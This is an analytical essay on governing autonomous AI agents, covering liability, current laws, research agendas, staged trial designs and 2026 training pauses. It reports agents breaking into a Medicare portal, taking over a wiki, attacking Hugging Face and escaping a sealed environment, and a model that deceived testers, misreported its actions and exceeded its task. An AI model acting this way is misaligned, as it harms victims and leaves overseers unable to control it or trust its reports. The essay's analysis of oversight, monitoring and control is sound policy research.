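If a person's agent used the same identifier to visit a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a job website, those sites could combine their records. An agent could instead use a different identifier on each site, with a registrar that would reveal the owner only under a court order. But the registrar would hold a list that criminals and governments might want. Full logs carry a similar danger, because a payment agent's records contain suppliers' bank details. A sensible compromise is to keep short records of permissions and actions for years. The text the agent read would be deleted much sooner, unless somebody reported an incident.

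Fixed costs are hardest on small developers. A €50,000 annual audit costs 50 cents per customer for a company with 100,000 customers, but €250 per customer for one with 200. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, which few companies could afford. If websites accepted identifiers only from a few large companies, those companies could also decide which agents people may use.

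Exempting small developers altogether would leave a gap, since a company with five employees can build an agent with access to thousands of bank accounts. It makes more sense to base the duties on an agent's permissions. An agent that only reads public pages might need nothing more than a contact address, while one that moves money would need signed permits and reliable records.

### What the rules say now

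The table includes the main rules and policies that developers and deployers might turn to.

| Rule or policy | Legal force | Names agents? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No | Requires that people can oversee, override and stop high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | No | Requires reports of serious incidents |
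| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No | Makes manufacturers pay individuals for certain kinds of harm |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) | Voluntary | Yes | Advises deployers to limit agents' risks and make named people accountable |
| China's opinions on agents (May 2026) | Government policy; companies face penalties only under other laws | Yes | Guides how officials promote and regulate agents |
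| Guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies (May 2026) | Advisory | Yes | Gives organisations security advice on using agents |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative (February 2026) | Voluntary standards, still in development | Yes | Works on agents' security, identity and ability to work together |
| California's SB 53 and AB 316 | Binding since January 2026 | No | SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents; AB 316 removes the "autonomous AI" defence |
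| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No | Requires large developers to report safety incidents |
| Australia's planned AI law | None yet; the government plans a bill for 2027 | Its review refers to "agentic cyber incidents" | Would create a regulator and mandatory reporting |

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the American standards initiative. All existing measures that specifically mention agents are voluntary, advisory or statements of policy. They can still affect court cases, because a judge may treat widely accepted guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do. The binding rules cover agents only when they count as AI systems, models or products of a particular kind.

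Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for human oversight. It requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They will apply first to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use, so Article 14 would not require anyone to supervise an agent that does this, even after 2027.

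Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki its agents had taken over. Fortune gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from a voluntary code of practice. Article 55 itself requires only that incidents be reported "without undue delay". If a 15-day deadline had run from 12 August in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

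The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so Article 55 may not cover internal tests of unreleased models. Several of the most serious known incidents came from such tests. According to Fortune, no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. California's reporting duty mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not cover the Medicare break-in either.

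Australia has moved furthest since October. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations from the rapid review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but the review text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) asks the government only to "consider" it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government has since promised a stronger law than the text requires, and plans to put mandatory protections before parliament in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

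Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says a company would be guilty if it developed a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor could then focus on the company's precautions instead of proving that someone knew about a particular break-in. The wording targets model developers, so it might not cover a firm that takes a well-made agent and removes its limits.

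### Unsettled legal questions

Courts will need a way to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Researchers could help by testing an agent repeatedly on the same forged letters, changing only the model, the surrounding software or the approval step each time. If better software prevented 90 per cent of the wrong payments and a better model only 10 per cent, that would be a reason to place more of the liability on the agent's developer. These shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. If a payment goes wrong only when the software misclassifies the payee and the firm has removed the approval step, fixing either fault would prevent the whole loss.

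Judges also need something to compare an agent with. They cannot tell whether one serious error in 5,000 invoices is careless without knowing how often clerks make the same error. Studies of ordinary human mistakes would help, although a clerk's error rate may be too lenient a standard for software whose flaws many firms share.

It is also unsettled whether an agent's written reasoning can serve as evidence. Some OpenAI agents wrote that their attack on Hugging Face was unethical, which would be damaging evidence if an employee had written it. But an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision, and what the company knew may depend on whether anyone there read the reasoning. Researchers could plant known causes for an agent's actions and measure how often the written reasoning reveals them.

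HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report incidents promptly. This could encourage reporting or let companies avoid the consequences of careless testing. If countries adopt different rules, researchers could compare the number of incidents companies report themselves with the number that outsiders discover first.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent keeps running after its owner has died or disappeared. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. Such a status would let a court take money from an agent's wallet. It could also let developers move risky work into agents with empty wallets, so that victims who won in court would collect nothing. A court could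 instead pursue the person who released the agent, or order the companies that host it to turn it off. It remains unsettled whether a host should pay for harm done before it knew about the agent.

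## What research should come before deployment, and should deployment wait for it?

Researchers can't study every open question about autonomous agents at once, and they can't answer some of them until people are already using such agents. Three groups have published research agendas, with different priorities because they wrote for different readers.

### Three agendas

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026. The organisers based a draft on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research topics, sent it to all attendees and revised it over several rounds. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The consensus covers technical research in four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them in use and preparing society for failures. The organisers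 made preparing society a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

The Consensus stresses three problems, though it gives no numbered ranking: deliberate misuse (especially for cyberattacks and sexual images), models that anyone can download and alter, and systems that can recognise when they are being tested or undermine oversight. For agents in operation, its priorities include confining them, defending them against prompt injection, monitoring them closely enough to step in during a run, and tracing what they did.

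The organisers deliberately left out policy research. They also looked for points of broad agreement, and a group that includes the companies building agents is unlikely to agree on whether anyone should build fully autonomous ones. The contributors do acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, so more research alone would not have prevented those incidents.

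In September 2025, Jacob Pratt and Thalia Khan set out a research agenda for policymakers in *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies. Its 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones come from published research and discussions with partners. The agenda groups them under understanding the technology, assessing its impact and evaluating what governments could do about it. Pratt and Khan begin with how agents differ from other AI systems, which laws already apply to them and how different countries are responding. These questions would help an official decide what to investigate, but to find out whether an agent fails too often, the official would also need the measuring methods that the Singapore agenda calls for.

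*AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, contains the only numbered rankings. After interviewing senior experts, the team held a workshop at which 14 participants scored possible priorities by importance. Seven other experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The team combined these scores into a measure of cost-effectiveness that also favored neglected areas. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only sharing information about incidents and a framework for managing the risks of agents ranked in the top ten on both lists. The framework ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness.

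These rankings cover security, so they offer little guidance on jobs, skills or political power. The item ranked most important would protect AI companies from foreign spies, but it wouldn't make a payment agent any safer to leave unsupervised. There is also a conflict of interest, because three of the writers work for Irregular, a company that sells adversarial security tests, and specifications for such tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The experts gave the scores and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but the way organisers frame the options can still affect a ranking.

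All three agendas call for more evidence about what agents do. But *AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 field guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that research on governing agents is at an early stage and that only a few people work on it. The agendas are less specific about what should happen after a bad result. For example, the Singapore Consensus calls for agreed risk thresholds but leaves others to set them.

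### Which studies can come when

Some research needs only a sealed laboratory, some needs a few real users, and some needs thousands. The table gives one example of each for the payment agent, along with the results that should decide what happens next. The thresholds are only illustrative.

| When | Question | Study | Stop if | Go on if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deployment | Does the agent respect its limits when its task is impossible? | 3,000 varied impossible tasks on a sealed network, with realistic opportunities to cheat | It deliberately breaks a limit even once | It never does |
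| In a limited trial | Does it make fewer than one serious error in 10,000 payments without approval? | 50 firms, 600 invoices each a month, for six months, with spending caps at the bank | There are 26 or more serious errors | There are 10 or fewer |
| After wide use begins | Do different firms' agents fail together? | 1,000 firms report serious errors to a neutral body every day | 12 or more occur on one day | A year passes without such a day |

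If the agent never breaks its limits in the laboratory test, the rule of three would support a claim that it does so in fewer than one impossible task in 1,000. This test should come first because a failure in real use would expose outsiders to harm they never agreed to risk. Tests of off-switches, and of whether an agent's mistakes can be undone in a simulated firm, also belong at this stage.

The limited trial would cover 180,000 payments. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, researchers would expect 18 serious errors. They would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing ten or fewer, and about a 4 per cent chance of seeing 26 or more. A count between 11 and 25 would not show whether the true rate was above or below one in 10,000, so the trial would have to continue. These probabilities assume that the errors are independent. If one forged letter fooled agents at ten firms, researchers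 should count both the ten losses and the one shared cause, and the trial would need many more firms to reach a clear conclusion.

Partnership on AI recommends testbeds and regulatory sandboxes for gathering such evidence. A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, unlike the sandbox in which a coding agent runs, which is a sealed-off part of a computer. For the payment agent, the regulator could require the spending caps, compensation for suppliers who lose money, and publication of the results even if they are bad. Firms might volunteer because they already keep good records. The agent might then do well in the trial but badly at an ordinary firm, so researchers should also recruit some disorganised firms.

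Some failures appear only when many agents operate together. The 1,000 firms in the last study would pay about 30,000 invoices each working day, and the permitted error rate would allow three serious errors a day. If errors were independent, a day with 12 or more would happen about once in 55 years, so one such day would be a good reason to stop adding firms and look for a common cause. If a shared flaw made the agents fail together on one working day in 100, a year of reports would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of those days.

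Some of this research can be done before deployment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026), based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for sandboxes that test how agents behave when they interact. But a sandbox with 50 firms can't reproduce an economy, and it won't show whether beginners can still find work or whether governments pay less attention to voters. Researchers can answer these questions only once agents are in wide use. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980: early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, changing it is difficult and expensive. Adding firms in stages would help, as would keeping enough trained clerks to take over from the agents.

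Every trial in the table leaves the bank's spending caps in place, so none tests a fully autonomous agent. Good results could justify raising the caps gradually, but removing the last cap would always go beyond what the trials had tested.

### From "riskier" to "do not build"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should take that last step, even in development. Their case has three main premises:

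1. The more control people give up to an agent, the more it puts people at risk.
2. An agent that can write and run code without limits could override human control, which makes the worst harms possible.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.

To reach the first premise, they collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, while for other values, such as efficiency and relevance to the user, both benefits and risks can increase. They based these conclusions on how agents work and did not count accidents at different autonomy levels.

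Taking decisions away from people probably increases risk in general, but not always. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an automatic classifier blocked far more of the dangerous ones than people did, so handing it the decision reduced the risk. A careful person with enough time and information might have done much better, so the result is better evidence about approval prompts than about human judgment.

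Even if every increase in autonomy added risk, the next one would still be worth making if it added more benefit than risk. Driving to a distant hospital is riskier than driving to a nearby one, but the better treatment may be worth it. If approving each payment costs a firm more than the harm it prevents, as in the earlier negligence example, removing approval may be sensible even though it makes the agent riskier. Removing the bank's daily limit as well might save an employee two hours a year but expose the firm's whole balance to a single fraud.

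The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, whose strength depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Under Mitchell and colleagues' code-based definition, hardly any commercial coding agent is fully autonomous if a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint. If it doesn't, the claim of no clear benefit is hard to defend, because programmers get a lot of use from such agents. The premise is much stronger for an agent with no practical human check. Some jobs, such as stopping a cyberattack, move too fast for a person to approve each step, but people can still decide beforehand which systems the agent may touch.

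Some researchers want fully autonomous agents because they think such agents would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human irrationality. Others expect any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone builds it. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error.

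That case supports human control where one mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. The human check worked because the person had separate sources of information and just enough time to compare them. A clerk approving her fortieth payment of the morning from the agent's own summary has no separate source and too little time to compare one.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues against development, but its evidence is mostly about what happens when agents are used. A ban on development could stop researchers from testing highly autonomous agents on sealed networks, so people would learn less about the danger. Under a ban on deployment alone, somebody could still steal a finished agent or release it without permission. On balance, the paper gives a strong reason never to remove the last human limit on an agent with broad permissions, but a weaker reason to forbid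 contained research.

### An AI that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. It would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability that reflects how uncertain the theories are.

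Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent. Before each action, it would estimate

P(harm) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(harm, if the theory is true and the agent acts)

Suppose an agent is about to send €7,000 to a supplier's new bank account. The system estimates a 90 per cent probability that the supplier has changed banks, which would make the payment harmless, and a 10 per cent probability that a fraudster wrote the letter, which would make a loss certain. The estimated probability of harm is therefore 10 per cent. If the firm allows at most 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the payment until somebody has phoned the supplier. An agent rewarded for clearing the inbox has an incentive to accept that the supplier has changed banks, but the guardrail is not rewarded for completed payments.

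Like the agent in the off-switch game, the guardrail can be confident and wrong when its theories leave out a possibility. A real system could not list every theory, so it would have to approximate the sum over them and might miss the one that matters. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to show that a trained model can estimate its uncertainty accurately, which is itself a research problem.

It may also be easy to turn the system into an agent. A programmer could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Developers did much the same in 2023 when they put scaffolds around language models. The design removes a reason for the AI to pursue goals of its own, but people could still give it goals.

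The practical objection is that others will build agents anyway, because customers want software that does the work. Bengio and colleagues can reply that a guardrail is useful even once agents exist, and the Singapore Consensus lists non-agentic guardrails as a priority. But each deployer must choose to use one. A guardrail that blocked 90 per cent of harmful actions and covered 80 per cent of agents would prevent 72 per cent of the harm if covered and uncovered agents were equally dangerous. They probably wouldn't be, since people who want an agent to do harm would leave the guardrail out. Scientist AI could therefore reduce accidents among cooperative firms, but it would not settle whether to allow agents outside that group.

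### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence?

Partnership on AI wants governments to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. It argues that nobody yet knows how people will use agents or what the effects will be. In 2025, it thought that poor reliability and security were holding back adoption and so giving officials time to prepare.

Rules written too early can require the wrong safeguards. If a government had required human approval for every command a coding agent ran, companies would have spent money on prompts that people approve almost automatically, and the law might have stopped them from switching to a better check. Detailed rules also take a long time to change, while companies release new models every few months.

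In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because harms that are new, spread over many people or hard to measure produce less evidence than other harms of the same size. Companies can also use calls for more research to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to make evidence available, and they list 15 goals that would help, including registers of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

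Events in 2026 strengthen the case for requiring companies to report incidents without waiting for more evidence. Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal because OpenAI chose to report it. If a government waits for evidence before requiring such reports, companies can withhold the evidence it is waiting for. OpenClaw and similar agents have also spread quickly, which weakens the 2025 argument that slow adoption gives officials time.

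The two positions are closer than they appear, because a duty to report incidents commits a government to very little. It doesn't restrict how a company builds an agent, and the government can repeal it if the reports turn out to be useless. The main disagreement is over rules that forbid something before anyone has shown it to be harmful. Whether to adopt such a rule should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily it could be reversed. A spending cap that proves too strict delays some payments and is easy to raise. Publishing a model that can run and copy itself without supervision can't be undone, so it makes sense to demand evidence of safety first.

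### What waiting costs

Delay has victims too. If a good agent could help a blind person get through a busy station, each year of waiting is another year without that help. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that wide use of an agent would cause permanent harm worth H, and that otherwise the agent would bring benefits of €10 billion a year. Waiting a year then costs €9 billion in expected benefits. Let s be the chance that research during that year would reveal a real danger and lead everyone to avoid it. Waiting is worthwhile if

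s × 0.1 × H > €9 billion

H would have to be above €90 billion if the research were certain to work, €180 billion if it had a 50 per cent chance, and €900 billion if it had a 10 per cent chance. Waiting helps in this model only if the research works, so a year in which nobody funds it, or in which agents recognise every test, loses the benefits without preventing the harm.

If people could reverse the harm within a week, H would be small and it would usually be better to learn from use. Much can be learned only that way. A firm may not discover that its safety depended on a phone call from the warehouse until nobody makes the call. This is a good reason to run limited trials, in which a failure does little harm, but a poor reason to remove every limit at once, because people might then learn the most important lesson only after the harm was done.

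Competition lowers s. If one company waits and its rivals don't, customers still get the agents and any harm they cause. The same applies to countries. Opponents of a slowdown often warn that restrictions would let China overtake the United States, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the broadcaster that warnings of extinction were "doomsday narratives". His company sells the chips that AI developers need, so a slowdown would cost it money. Donald Trump has called the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

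Competition may make it useless to wait alone, but it does not make deployment safe, and it is equally a reason to agree to wait together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They did not call for an immediate halt.

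### What companies did when the evidence fell short

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, although no law required it to. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own framework. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

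OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Online sceptics pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the new safeguards worked. A company could also cite safety to explain away a training run that had gone badly. Neither point shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed or that it used safety as an excuse, but it would be hard to rule out either without independent access.

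In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with results from a new test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual product safeguards, and that Astra never did. This was the right kind of test to run after the Hugging Face attack, but a zero rate means little without the number of runs.

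The result also did not carry over to the next version. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October and designed for more complex work with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back.

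Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. Customers want an agent that works alone to be persistent, but persistence also kept the agents in the July attack looking for another way to pass. If the trade-off is as strong as Jain suggests, developers can't assume that an agent will become safer to leave unsupervised as it gets better at finishing its work.

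In late September OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models and using tools with them, after an agent in a supposedly sealed environment reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had left a few connections open for logging and other services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. According to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*, training resumed on 1 October after eleven days, with a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

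These steps were substantial, since the company gave up training time and held back a product. It also changed its procedures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written safety arguments before any major reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as a goal the company hasn't reached. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. This resembles a staged trial, except that the company running it also sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has met it.

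Outside scrutiny has increased. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the pledge.

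In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes as its first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development. The company also rated it "critical" for cyber risk, and responded with more monitoring and stricter filters rather than withholding the model. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence that they do.

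### Calls for a law

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next main model from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. The delay would last at least six weeks, and smaller research projects would continue. Together with OpenAI's two training pauses, it adds up to about ten weeks. The three delays gave the companies time to repair their own security, but a six-month trial of unsupervised payment agents would take longer than all of them combined.

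Amodei also argued that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed risk assessments before training, internal use and release, along with outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, a regulator could block a dangerous model. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

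On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Such limits need a measure that companies can compare. Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). In its usual form, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p)

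where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would score 4, and a perfect model would score 1. The site lists scores of 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models, so these figures must use a different scale.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly measure performance on the tasks people care about, and that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Perplexity also stays the same when a deployer gives an agent a bank password or turns off human approval, though either change can make the agent far more dangerous.

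By early December these proposals had produced no new American law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, so it could pay for audits more easily than a start-up could. According to Ya Libnan, safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. The fixed cost of complying would matter less if the strictest duties applied only to models with dangerous capabilities and agents with risky permissions, whatever the size of the company.

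Amodei's proposals mostly concern companies that train powerful models. The proposals could keep a dangerous model off the market, but they would leave many decisions about autonomy to the customer. A firm could still connect an approved model to its bank account and switch off the approval step without running a trial.
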